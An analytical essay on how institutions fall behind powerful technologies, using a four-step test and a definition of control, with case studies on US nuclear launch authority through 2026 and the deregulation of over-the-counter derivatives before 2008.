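# Outdated governance of powerful technology and the risk of a future that no one fully understands

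## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A governance gap exists when a technology does things that the institutions responsible for it cannot see, understand or change. Almost every new technology creates one, because legislators write rules for the machines and companies they know, and inventors then build different ones. Most of these gaps are small. A stronger claim is that when institutions fall behind a powerful technology, decisions pass to people or systems that no public body can see into, and society ends up in a situation that nobody chose or can explain.

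The worry is older than the current debate about artificial intelligence. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) has a chapter called "Complexity and the Loss of Agency". Since the claim is about technology in general, it can be tested against past cases. American nuclear weapons since 1945, over-the-counter derivatives before the 2008 financial crisis, Boeing's 737 MAX and social media under a 1996 statute all at first seem to confirm it. Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer look more like counterexamples, since rules came early. Two AI governance episodes, the EU AI Act and the AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026, are too recent for anyone to know how they will end.

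### A chain of four steps

The claim is hard to disprove when stated loosely, because almost any disaster that involves a machine and an old law will seem to support it. Breaking it into a chain of four assertions makes it easier to test, because a case can contradict any one of them.

1. The technology changes.
2. The rules and institutions that govern it do not.
3. The people responsible can no longer see or understand what they govern.
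4. Control passes elsewhere, or harm follows that nobody intended.

A technology can change without raising new legal questions. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) gives the example of the electric can opener in *Recurring Dilemmas*. Institutions also sometimes adapt in reasonable time. The American rules of civil procedure date from the 1930s, and the rule on what a party must hand over in a lawsuit listed papers, books and photographs. By 1970 enough businesses used computers that the drafters added computer data.

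Officials may also work under old rules and still see well enough. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, makes this point about pollution. An engine or a factory process may be new, but the substances that come out of it are familiar ones that behave in familiar ways. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they did anything about the exhaust, and then they largely caught up. Nor does ignorance have to end in harm. Nobody can work out in advance every way in which an airliner might fail, yet fatal accidents in civil aviation have declined for decades. The article credits redundant layers of safety, standard designs and competent operators who learn from small failures. (The 737 MAX is the hard case for that judgement.)

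The claim requires all four steps to hold, so it can be much less likely than any one of them. To take an invented figure, if each step had a 70% chance of holding given the steps before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24).

A case can also end badly because officials give in to political pressure. The same article describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where fleets overfish despite laws and agencies that exist to prevent it. Nobody knows exactly how many fish can be caught without depleting a fishery, and political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic end of the range. The agency in such a fishery is monitoring the right problem and has the powers it needs, but it gives way. That is a failure of government, but it is weak evidence that institutions are outdated.

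The "or" in the last step also joins two different outcomes. Control may pass to a company whose executives know exactly what they want. That may be just as bad for democracy as a future that nobody chose, but someone would have chosen it, and someone could probably explain it.

### Three meanings of "no one fully understands"

The phrase "no one fully understands" can mean that no single person understands the whole system, that no institution has brought together the scattered knowledge of it, or that no one could explain it even with full access. Evidence for the first and mildest claim does not establish the third and most alarming one.

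Suppose airliners of one model begin to stop late on wet runways. No engineer at the manufacturer understands the entire aircraft, but the company keeps the drawings and the airlines report the landings. An investigator uses both to trace the problem to a brake valve, and the regulator grounds the fleet until the airlines have replaced the valve. The gaps in each person's knowledge did not stop them from finding and fixing the fault together.

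Suppose instead that the supplier knows it altered the valve, the airlines know that some landings run long, and nobody has the duty or the right to put the two facts together. All the knowledge exists, but nobody has grounds to order a stop until an aircraft runs off the runway.

Or suppose that a control program adjusts an aircraft's brakes in ways that its own designers cannot trace, even with every drawing and log in front of them. The regulator still has some control, because it can ground the fleet. But it cannot work out which landings are at risk or whether a repair has fixed the fault, so it must either keep the aircraft on the ground or guess whether they are safe to fly.

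A reporting duty, or an inspector with a right of access, can solve the problem when different parties each hold part of the relevant knowledge. Access does not help when nobody can explain the system, and the options are then research, restriction or doing without it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI, between developers not understanding what they have built and developers building faster than anyone can check. It treats the second problem as a choice, since checking takes time and competitors will not wait. If this is right, some things about AI seem mysterious only because developers have not taken the time to check them.

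### Why rules fall behind

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and agencies that govern it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes it in a chapter of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 volume he edited with Allenby and Herkert. He argues that technology is speeding up, citing computing power, DNA sequencing, the resolution of brain scans and the growth of internet connections. He also argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower than they were a few decades ago. As a result, he says, some problems fall under frameworks that no longer fit them, and others get no meaningful oversight.

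Marchant thinks that American law rests on a static picture of society. His best example is a statute in which Congress tied certain legal requirements to the official limit for ground-level ozone, a pollutant in smog, without allowing for a change in that limit. Yet the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise the limit periodically. Anyone who took scientific progress seriously would have foreseen the conflict. To force a fresh look at old assumptions, Marchant proposes remedies that include compulsory periodic reviews and sunset clauses, which make a law lapse unless legislators renew it.

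*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes a summary of the idea from a 2009 book by Larry Downes: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Downes mostly welcomed this. His summary compares quantities that have no common unit. A chip that runs twice as fast does not require twice as many statutes, and most of Marchant's evidence of acceleration concerns components like chips rather than their effects on people. Bennett Moses thinks the image of a race between law and technology overstates the problem.

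David Collingridge set out what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in a passage that Genus and Stirling reproduce in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). While a technology is young, society could still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". By then factories, habits and livelihoods depend on the technology, a condition that Collingridge called entrenchment. Even a parliament that could legislate overnight, and so had no pacing problem, would face this dilemma.

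Collingridge used energy planning as an example of how entrenchment reinforces itself. Planners expect demand to grow and build large power stations as a precaution. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and demand grows, so the forecast looks correct. Collingridge still thought control was possible. He wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, to keep alternatives available, and to distrust projects with long lead times, huge units and high capital costs.

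If the dilemma were a law of nature, all control of technology would be impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that forty years of environmental and safety regulation show otherwise. The dilemma's weak point is its assumption that a new technology must bring unfamiliar harms, which is often false. The article adds that regulators who lag can still succeed by catching up, but only if the damage is gradual and reversible enough to correct later. Collingridge's scheme also has a political gap. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence over it.

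### What new technology does to existing law

"The law is out of date" is too vague to check against a case. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four types, with examples from otherwise unrelated fields.

- New conduct may need a law of its own. Of the 94,787 new American freight cars in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes, at a time when railway work killed many employees. Congress made safety equipment compulsory in 1893.
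- Existing law may give no clear answer. When a divorced couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial judge applied the law on the custody of children. The state's supreme court held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and weighed the interests of the two parties instead.
- Existing law may give a clear answer that defeats its own purpose, because it covers too much or too little. American courts admitted a business record as evidence, without testimony from its author, only if it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers overwrite their records constantly, so reliable accounts fell outside the rule until many courts altered it.
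- The reason for a rule may have disappeared. A Californian provision of 1872 conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. This made sense when nobody could test paternity. Litigants were using blood tests by the 1930s, and the rule gave way to them in 1980.

All of these can happen even when officials understand the technology well. They are failures at the second step of the chain, and they are not enough on their own to lead to the third.

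Every rule precise enough to obey contains some guess about what is possible, so even a law that mentions no particular technology can become outdated. Bennett Moses uses car brakes as an example. A law that requires one type of anti-lock brake is unfair to other brakes that work equally well. A law that sets a maximum stopping distance is better, but it would no longer fit if someone built a car that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. Lawmakers could make the wording more and more general, but they would end up with a duty to preserve human life, which is too vague for a car designer to follow. She therefore relies on courts, agencies and law reform bodies to adapt the law, more than on drafting. If the legislators' guess was sensible when they made it, they may be to blame for responding slowly, but not necessarily for having written a bad law.

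### Measuring the delay

Slowness needs a clock. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, supplies one for robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body. Observational lag is the time between a change in how a technology is used and a public body reliably seeing it. Institutional lag is the time between a public body seeing a problem and responding in substance. (Liu adds a distributive lag, the wait until support reaches the workers or regions that lose out.)

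Warehouses show why the observation can take so long. Robots may take over the carrying while people go on picking and packing. This change doesn't appear in employment statistics, which only record who has a job. Liu therefore measures how often and how quickly reports arrive and what share of the machines they cover, since an agency that reacts within a week but can see only a tenth of the machines is not fast overall.

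The end of an institutional lag is hard to date because governments usually respond in some way, such as by holding hearings or expressing concern. Liu counts a response as substantive when it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded mechanism or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.

This test is useful, but a formal review changes nobody's duties on the day it opens, and some reviews produce no change. For historical cases, it seems safer to measure the lag up to the first binding or funded step and to record the review separately. By this measure, the Californian paternity rule had an institutional lag of four to five decades. It had almost no observational lag, because the blood tests were openly used in court.

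Liu proposes his scheme without claiming to have validated its thresholds. He also warns that lag is not the same as an absence of rules, and that history shows no simple path from technological upheaval to political breakdown. In his examples, late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, institutions that fell behind were one of several causes of the breakdown.

### What counts as control

Delay matters because someone may lose control in the meantime. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the most usable definition of control. It exists only where some person can detect that something is seriously wrong, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system, and reverse what was done. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. An auditor who may only publish a report does not have control in this sense, because they can detect a problem and perhaps challenge the decision, but cannot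 stop the system or reverse what was done.

An organisation can meet some parts of the test but not others, and its organisation chart may not show this. A switch provides technical control, but it is of little use without institutional control, which means having someone with the information, independence and time to use it. Someone may also have the power to act and not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concern for years. It never used the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. If a decision is irreversible, the fourth part of the test no longer applies, and control depends entirely on stopping the decision beforehand.

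The test was written for organisations that build, fund, regulate or use AI, and it is easier to meet than a test of democratic control, which would require citizens to be able to do the four things it covers through elected and accountable bodies. An engineer inside a company might meet all four criteria even if the public meets none.

### Six questions for every case

Each case gets the same questions, so that a success cannot escape the scrutiny that a disaster receives.

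1. What did the rules assume? Without the original guess, nobody can tell a rule that events overtook from one that was bad on the day it passed.
2. What changed? The answer dates the start of the observational lag. It also exposes cases in which the technology stood still and only politics moved.
3. Who knew what? This separates scattered knowledge from real inexplicability, and both from the fishery problem, where officials knew enough and gave way. The answer has to come from documents of the time, since hindsight makes every warning look louder than it was.
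4. Who could stop it? The four-part test applies here to people and bodies with actual legal powers, and it matters whether anyone ever used those powers.
5. What followed? Harm after a gap is not yet harm because of it. Each case needs some account of what better rules would plausibly have prevented, and of whether anyone intended the result.
6. How and when did the gap close? A gap that closes after five years supports a much milder conclusion than one that stays open, and the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces their part in the economy, culture and the state, is a prediction of the latter kind. The manner of closing matters too, because institutions that act only after a catastrophe offer little comfort where the first catastrophe might be irreversible.

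## Nuclear weapons and the American constitution, from 1945

The American constitution of 1787 gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. The men who wrote it assumed that a war would normally begin slowly enough for a legislature to debate it, but they allowed for emergencies. An early draft let Congress "make" war, and the delegates changed the word to "declare" so that a president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote.

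Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor who has written a book against nuclear weapons on constitutional grounds, sees the need for soldiers as another check on war. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) reports her view that a war "doesn't get fought if the population doesn't want it fought". Her examples include the 250,000 men who deserted from the Confederate army.

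Nuclear weapons weakened democratic control over war in two ways. In 1945 one bomber crew could destroy a city, and by the 1960s a missile could fly from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour. A president who wanted to fire back before it landed had only minutes to decide. The government also kept most facts about the weapons secret. Officials knew what the bomb could do, so this case is mainly a test of whether outdated governance leads to a loss of democratic control even when the people in charge understand the technology.

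### A secret project and a secrecy law

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, cost about two billion dollars. The War Department hid the money in broad military budgets and told only a handful of congressional leaders what it was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military spending, stopped asking about the project's factories in 1943 at the request of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2025) summarises the historian Alex Wellerstein's account, in which Truman learned about the bomb only when he became president in April 1945.

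Very few people could have said no at this stage. Stimson formally approved the atomic strikes on 25 July 1945, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. A 1943 agreement also required the United States to get Britain's consent before using the weapon against anyone else, which gave Britain a formal veto that Congress lacked.

Congress then moved quickly, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. The act put the weapons programme under a civilian commission and created a joint committee of both houses with a right to information about the programme. It also created a new kind of secret. Normally an official has to decide to classify a document, but under the act, information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons was secret from the moment it existed until the commission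 chose to release it.

The law was new and written for this technology, so this case does not fit well with the idea that outdated law causes the loss of control. The law gave a few members of Congress access to information about the programme and made it a crime to share that information with anyone else.

### The failure of international control

In the same year, governments tried to create an international body that could overrule national governments on atomic energy. The United Nations General Assembly voted unanimously in January 1946 to set up an atomic energy commission, on terms that the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had agreed in Moscow. In June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the Baruch Plan. Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. It could punish violators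 independently of the Security Council, so no great power could use its veto to protect itself. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and inspection later. It also refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent the plan was never put into effect.

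American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* blames Baruch, who broke the Moscow agreement by removing the matter from the Security Council's control. He probably made a deal harder to reach. But the Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, and Stalin had little reason to admit inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. A plan that kept the veto would still have needed inspections. Both governments understood the danger of an arms race, but neither trusted the other enough to make the first concession.

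After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Truman had to decide whether to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against it. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes "a secret debate with only a few participants" and argues that both governments may have missed a chance for arms control, since neither ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the joint committee and was the member of Congress best placed to restrain the program, had pressed him to do so.

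### How the decision came to rest with one person

Sole presidential authority began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the head of the Manhattan Project reported that another bomb would soon be ready. The army's chief of staff replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". According to a cabinet member's diary, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Presidency Took Control of America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Truman had found the thought of killing another 100,000 people "too horrible".

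The rule became firmer over the next decade. A 1948 policy paper left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president. Under the 1956 version, *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (reproduced by Wellerstein, 2020), the military would use nuclear weapons "as authorized by the President", who would also decide on any advance authorisation.

The need to respond quickly to an attack cannot have been the original reason for giving the president sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons. Truman claimed the decision when no other country had the bomb, and the Soviet Union didn't test an intercontinental missile until 1957. In the 1940s the president and the generals competed for control of the decision, and Congress did not insist on a share. Defenders of sole authority usually say that a nuclear attack leaves no time for anyone else to take part, which may be a good reason to keep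 the arrangement.

Presidents sometimes used the power to refuse. During the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, Eisenhower overruled commanders who were ready to use nuclear weapons against China, as The New York Sun's *Eisenhower Opposed Using Nuclear Weapons* reports from declassified Air Force documents.

### Advance delegation and electronic locks

Concentrating authority in one person creates a weakness, since an enemy might kill that person first. Eisenhower responded with predelegation, authorising senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies without a further order. He began in the mid-1950s with the air defence of American territory, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified documents. He later supported broader instructions for cases such as a missile attack on the United States when nobody could reach the president.

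The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Draft) describes a February 1957 text under which commanders could use only as many weapons as necessary, against military targets, and had to report to the president at once. Eisenhower approved instructions for top commanders in late 1959. The files suggest that Kennedy and Johnson continued them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

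Voters had no official confirmation of any of this until the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) made the first documents public, more than 38 years after the 1959 instructions. Parts of the orders to individual commanders are still classified. In 1976 a House committee had heard testimony about advance authority for air defence, so the secret was not perfect, but it was hard to write a law based on rumour.

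The secrecy affected at least one election. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate in 1964, had suggested giving NATO's commander authority over smaller nuclear weapons, and the Democrats attacked him as reckless. Johnson apparently had his own advance instructions in force at the time. Voters debated whether commanders should have such authority without knowing that some commanders already had it.

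During these years the president could have withdrawn the instructions and a commander could have declined to use them, but Congress and the voters could do neither. The National Security Archive notes that the presidents issued the instructions partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic nuclear exchange, and tried to prevent impulsive use.

Electronic locks returned some of this authority to the centre. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent a weapon from working until someone enters a code. Members of the joint committee visited NATO bases in 1960, found American weapons on allied aircraft under very light guard, and pressed for a technical remedy. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962. This is Congress's clearest success in this history, and it depended on a few legislators with security clearances seeing the problem for themselves. The locks restrained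 allied crews and American officers but not the president, and missile submarines went without them for the rest of the Cold War.

### Dahl on guardians

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, was worried about atomic secrecy as early as 1953. Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) quotes an essay in which he called control over atomic decisions "a kind of indigestible element" in American democratic politics. Secrecy had given a few people control over these decisions, but he suspected that the public would be unable to control them even without secrecy.

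Dahl developed the argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Citizens, he argued, had in effect handed decisions about nuclear weapons to guardians. The term comes from Plato, who wanted a small class with superior knowledge and virtue to rule. Dahl thought the case for guardianship failed even in nuclear policy, where it looks strongest because the subject is technical and a mistake could kill millions. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture drawn from the book, sets out his reasons.

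The most important choices are moral. Is it right to threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight? If Soviet missiles had already destroyed American cities, what would be the point of destroying Soviet cities? When would surrender be better than continuing? Strategists' training doesn't make them better than other people at answering these questions, and Dahl thought that specialisation might even dull their moral sense.

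Dahl also doubted the experts' practical judgement. In the 1970s the United States began putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Using little more than common sense, critics predicted that the Soviet Union would copy this and make arms control harder, and it did. By the time Dahl wrote, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads. He also mentioned that in 1982 the warning centre for North American air defence still lacked a reliable emergency power supply.

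Experts cannot settle a choice that involves both uncertainty and a trade-off between values. Dahl imagines two strategies. One offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if it fails, nearly all Americans die. The other is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill perhaps a quarter of Americans. More knowledge would improve these estimates, but it would not determine which gamble is correct.

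Finally, guardians may not stay virtuous, and Dahl thought nobody had found a reliable way to select good ones or remove bad ones. He distinguished delegated authority, which the people can take back, from alienated authority, which they can recover only by revolution. True guardians would have alienated authority.

This distinction also limits how far the argument applies to the United States. Dahl concedes that the American officials who made nuclear decisions were subject to political control formally and, to some extent, in practice. His warhead example concerns a purchase that took years and that Congress funded. Citizens had plenty of time to take part, so he has a strong case that experts should not have settled it alone. He says much less about how citizens could take part in a decision made in ten minutes.

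### Scarry's constitutional argument

Scarry thinks this last problem makes the weapons themselves unacceptable. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) she calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons, because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number. Unlike a conventional war, a nuclear strike does not need the consent of Congress or the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, so in her view no arrangement for governing these weapons can be compatible with the constitution. She wants Congress to recover its power over war and the nuclear states to dismantle their arsenals.

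She claims that the bomb disabled Congress, which has not formally declared war since 1945, but the bomb probably sped up a shift that had other causes. Truman went to war in Korea in 1950 without a declaration, and the United States fought that war with conventional weapons. Presidents had also sent forces into action without declarations long before the bomb existed. *Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1982), a reply to an earlier constitutional argument of this kind, observes that the power to declare war limits a president's use of any weapon, nuclear or not, before hostilities begin.

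The same reply supports Scarry on a narrower point. If the limit covers all weapons, a president who launches an unprovoked nuclear strike violates it as surely as one who orders an invasion. Retaliation is different because the framers allowed presidents to repel a sudden attack, although firing back at another country doesn't repel missiles already in the air.

Her evidence on secrecy is stronger. She counts nine occasions on which presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to nuclear war. The public knew about only one of them at the time, the Cuban missile crisis. It learned of the others 30 or 40 years later, when voters could no longer hold most of the people responsible to account. She suggests that presidents should report each year how often they considered using nuclear weapons.

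### Elections, speed and public pressure

The simplest reply to both writers is that Americans elect the president to make this decision and can elect someone else four years later. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), accepts that this is a form of representation but considers it inadequate. Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a devastating response, and the threat works best if the enemy believes it. A candidate who would never fire must therefore sound the same as one who would. Voters who want a president to make the threat but never carry it out cannot tell which candidate agrees with them. They can still judge a candidate's temperament, as they tried to do in 1964 and 2016, but that falls short of consenting to a policy.

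Another reply is that deterrence requires speed, and speed requires a single decision-maker. Van Buuren shows that this holds only in some circumstances, such as when missiles are already on their way. A president considering a first strike usually has longer. According to a 1985 American estimate, the president would have two or three days to make that decision if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. A few legislators or judges could take part in that time.

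Even retaliation need not be immediate. Submarines can survive an attack and fire days or weeks later, and India plans for delayed retaliation. But the elected government may not survive that long, and if nobody fires before the enemy missiles land, the decision may fall to an unelected officer. Keeping the decision in elected hands is therefore a reason to make it quickly, which excludes almost everyone who was elected. The speed argument gives some support to sole authority over retaliation and very little to sole authority over a first strike. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, but that governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic than it is.

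The best evidence that citizens kept some control comes from nuclear testing. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Fallout was hard to keep secret because scientists outside government could measure it. Researchers in St. Louis found radioactive strontium in children's milk teeth. Scientists organised petitions, and tens of thousands of women demonstrated in 1961. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

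Public pressure was only one cause of the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Kennedy wanted an agreement. The treaty also allowed tests to continue underground, where the United States went on to conduct most of the tests in its history. Still, citizens detected a harm, challenged the policy and got the government to stop the tests that were poisoning them. They had the evidence and several years to use it. Congress has similar influence over the arsenal because it has to pay for it, but neither public pressure nor control of funding gives citizens or Congress a say in a launch.

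### Launch authority and arms treaties in 2026

The president still has sole authority to order a nuclear strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) states that the president needs no agreement from military advisers or Congress, and International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026) describes the same policy in the spring of 2026. The latter also reports a retired intelligence analyst's unproven claim that the country's most senior general had blocked Donald Trump from using the codes. If the claim were true, the general would have exceeded his powers to stop the president.

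Congress has examined the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike but has not changed it. Senators questioned that authority at a hearing in 2017, during Trump's first term, and members have repeatedly introduced bills to require a declaration of war before a nuclear first strike. None has become law. The Defense Department is replacing much of the command system, which by some estimates has 250 separate parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but the new equipment will support the same authority.

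New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), this left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer.

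The American justification was that New START was out of date. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes an under secretary of state who called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", given China's growing arsenal. That is a reasonable complaint about a two-country treaty, but it doesn't explain why no limits are better than old ones, particularly as China, which has far fewer weapons, refuses to join. The Senate had voted to approve the treaty in 2010, but no vote was needed for its limits to end.

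On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping declared in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

Control over the launch decision passed to the president alone. Citizens and Congress kept slower forms of influence over testing, spending and treaties. They have no legal means of stopping a launch order, and nobody could reverse its effects, so on the four-part test democratic control over the launch itself is lost. The weapons explain much of that loss for retaliation within minutes, but the loss of control over a first strike was a political choice that Congress could still try to change. More than eighty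 years after Hiroshima, it has not done so, even though the arrangement is no longer secret and is easy to understand.

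## Over-the-counter derivatives and the financial crisis of 2008

In the nuclear case, Congress left in place an arrangement it could have changed. For over-the-counter derivatives, it passed a law in 2000 that stopped federal and state regulators from supervising most of the market. When a financial panic began eight years later, the officials responding to it did not know which firms owed what to whom.

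A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, the price of oil or a company's ability to repay its debts. Some derivatives trade on public exchanges, while over-the-counter derivatives are private contracts negotiated between two parties. Most over-the-counter derivatives serve an ordinary purpose. The IMF's *Stymied Reform* (2015) gives the examples of farmers who lock in a price for their crop and airlines that protect themselves against rising fuel prices.

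### How a credit default swap works

A credit default swap is a derivative that works much like insurance on a loan. Suppose a pension fund owns a $10 million bond and worries that the company that issued it will go bankrupt. A bank agrees to cover any loss from a default over the next five years for $100,000 a year, 1% of the bond's face value. If the company survives, the fund pays $500,000 in total and gets nothing back. If the company defaults at once and the bond is then worth only $4 million, the bank pays the fund the missing $6 million.

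Unlike someone who insures a house, the buyer of a credit default swap does not have to own what is insured. Many speculators can buy protection on the same bond if they expect the company that issued it to fail, so the losses on the swaps can be many times the loss on the bond.

The seller may also need cash long before any default. If investors begin to doubt the company after a year, the price of new protection might rise to 3%. Replacing the fund's contract would then cost an extra $200,000 a year for four years, so the contract is worth about $800,000 more to the fund (ignoring interest and the chance that the payments stop early). Many contracts require the seller to hand over that amount in collateral immediately. A seller with thousands of such contracts can run out of cash before any borrower has missed a payment.

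Now suppose the bank does not want the risk. It buys the same protection from an insurer for 0.8% a year, keeps the $20,000 difference and considers itself safe. The insurer does the same with a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients. If the company defaults, the hedge fund should pay $6 million to the insurer, which pays the bank, which pays the pension fund. But if the hedge fund has no money, the insurer must pay the bank with its own money, and if the insurer can't, the bank must pay the pension fund with its own. The pension fund's $6 million may therefore depend on a hedge fund it has never heard of.

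Anyone who could read all three contracts would see the chain immediately, but each firm sees only its own, so this is a case of scattered knowledge. People negotiated and signed these contracts, unlike the split-second automated trades of the 2010 "flash crash". A regulator with a right to the records could in principle have put the contracts together.

Figures for the size of the market are easy to misread because they usually give the notional amount, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments. In the example, the three contracts have a combined notional amount of $30 million, but there is only one $10 million bond, so the loss passed along the chain cannot exceed $10 million. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) cites an estimate by Congress's audit office that such contracts were worth about 3% of their notional amount.

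### What the old rules assumed

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is the federal agency that oversees futures, which are standard contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. A 1974 law required most derivatives to trade on exchanges supervised by the CFTC. The law was written for standard contracts traded in a public marketplace.

Swaps did not fit the rules for exchange-traded futures, because the parties wrote each swap for their own needs and were supposed to check each other's ability to pay. In January 1993 the CFTC used a new power from Congress to exempt swaps between sophisticated parties from nearly all its rules, but not from those against fraud and manipulation. The exemption excluded standardised, interchangeable contracts and any that traded on a common trading system.

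The market outgrew this second set of assumptions within five years. By mid-1997, members of the industry's trade association held contracts with a notional amount of $28.7 trillion, 154% more than at the end of 1994. Some products had become more standardized, firms were proposing systems to trade or process them centrally, and less experienced customers had entered the market. Congress's auditors had identified 360 substantial losses among derivatives users.

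As early as 1992, bankers admitted in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that they did not fully understand derivatives, according to Institutional Investor. The magazine warned at the time that derivatives ran invisibly through the whole financial system and could therefore make a containable problem elsewhere much worse.

### The request for comment

In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), under its chair Brooksley Born, published a concept release, a paper in which an agency asks for comments before it decides whether to propose any rules. The CFTC asked whether swap dealers should register, report to it or hold minimum capital, and whether clearing houses should process the contracts. It also asked whether credit ratings gave customers enough assurance that a dealer could pay. That question proved relevant because the insurer AIG later sold huge amounts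 of protection against defaults on the strength of its rating.

The paper was cautious. The CFTC wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and was open to loosening its rules as well as tightening them. It thought capital requirements might be unnecessary. Existing exemptions would stay in force, and any new restriction would apply only to future contracts. In her statement that day (CFTC, 1998), Born said that changes in the market required the agency to review its regulations.

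Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), responded the same day. They expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction, according to POGO, a group that investigates government. Clinton administration papers released later show that officials had already argued about derivatives at a meeting in April.

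Their best argument concerned legal certainty. If swaps were legally futures, a swap outside an exchange was lawful only because of the exemption, and a firm losing money on one might ask a court to declare it void. The SEC told Congress that the rules under discussion would have to rest on a finding that swaps were futures or commodity options. SIA (1998), a comment letter from the securities industry's trade association, added that Congress had reserved this question for itself. According to InvestmentNews, Jim Leach, the Republican chairman of the House banking committee, thought the other three agencies understood the market better than the CFTC did.

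The worry about legal uncertainty had some basis, because a regulator's questions can unsettle a market. But the CFTC had said it would leave existing contracts alone, and Congress could have removed the doubt with a sentence declaring swaps enforceable. Congress could also have required parties to report their swaps, since regulators can know who owes what without making the contracts any less enforceable.

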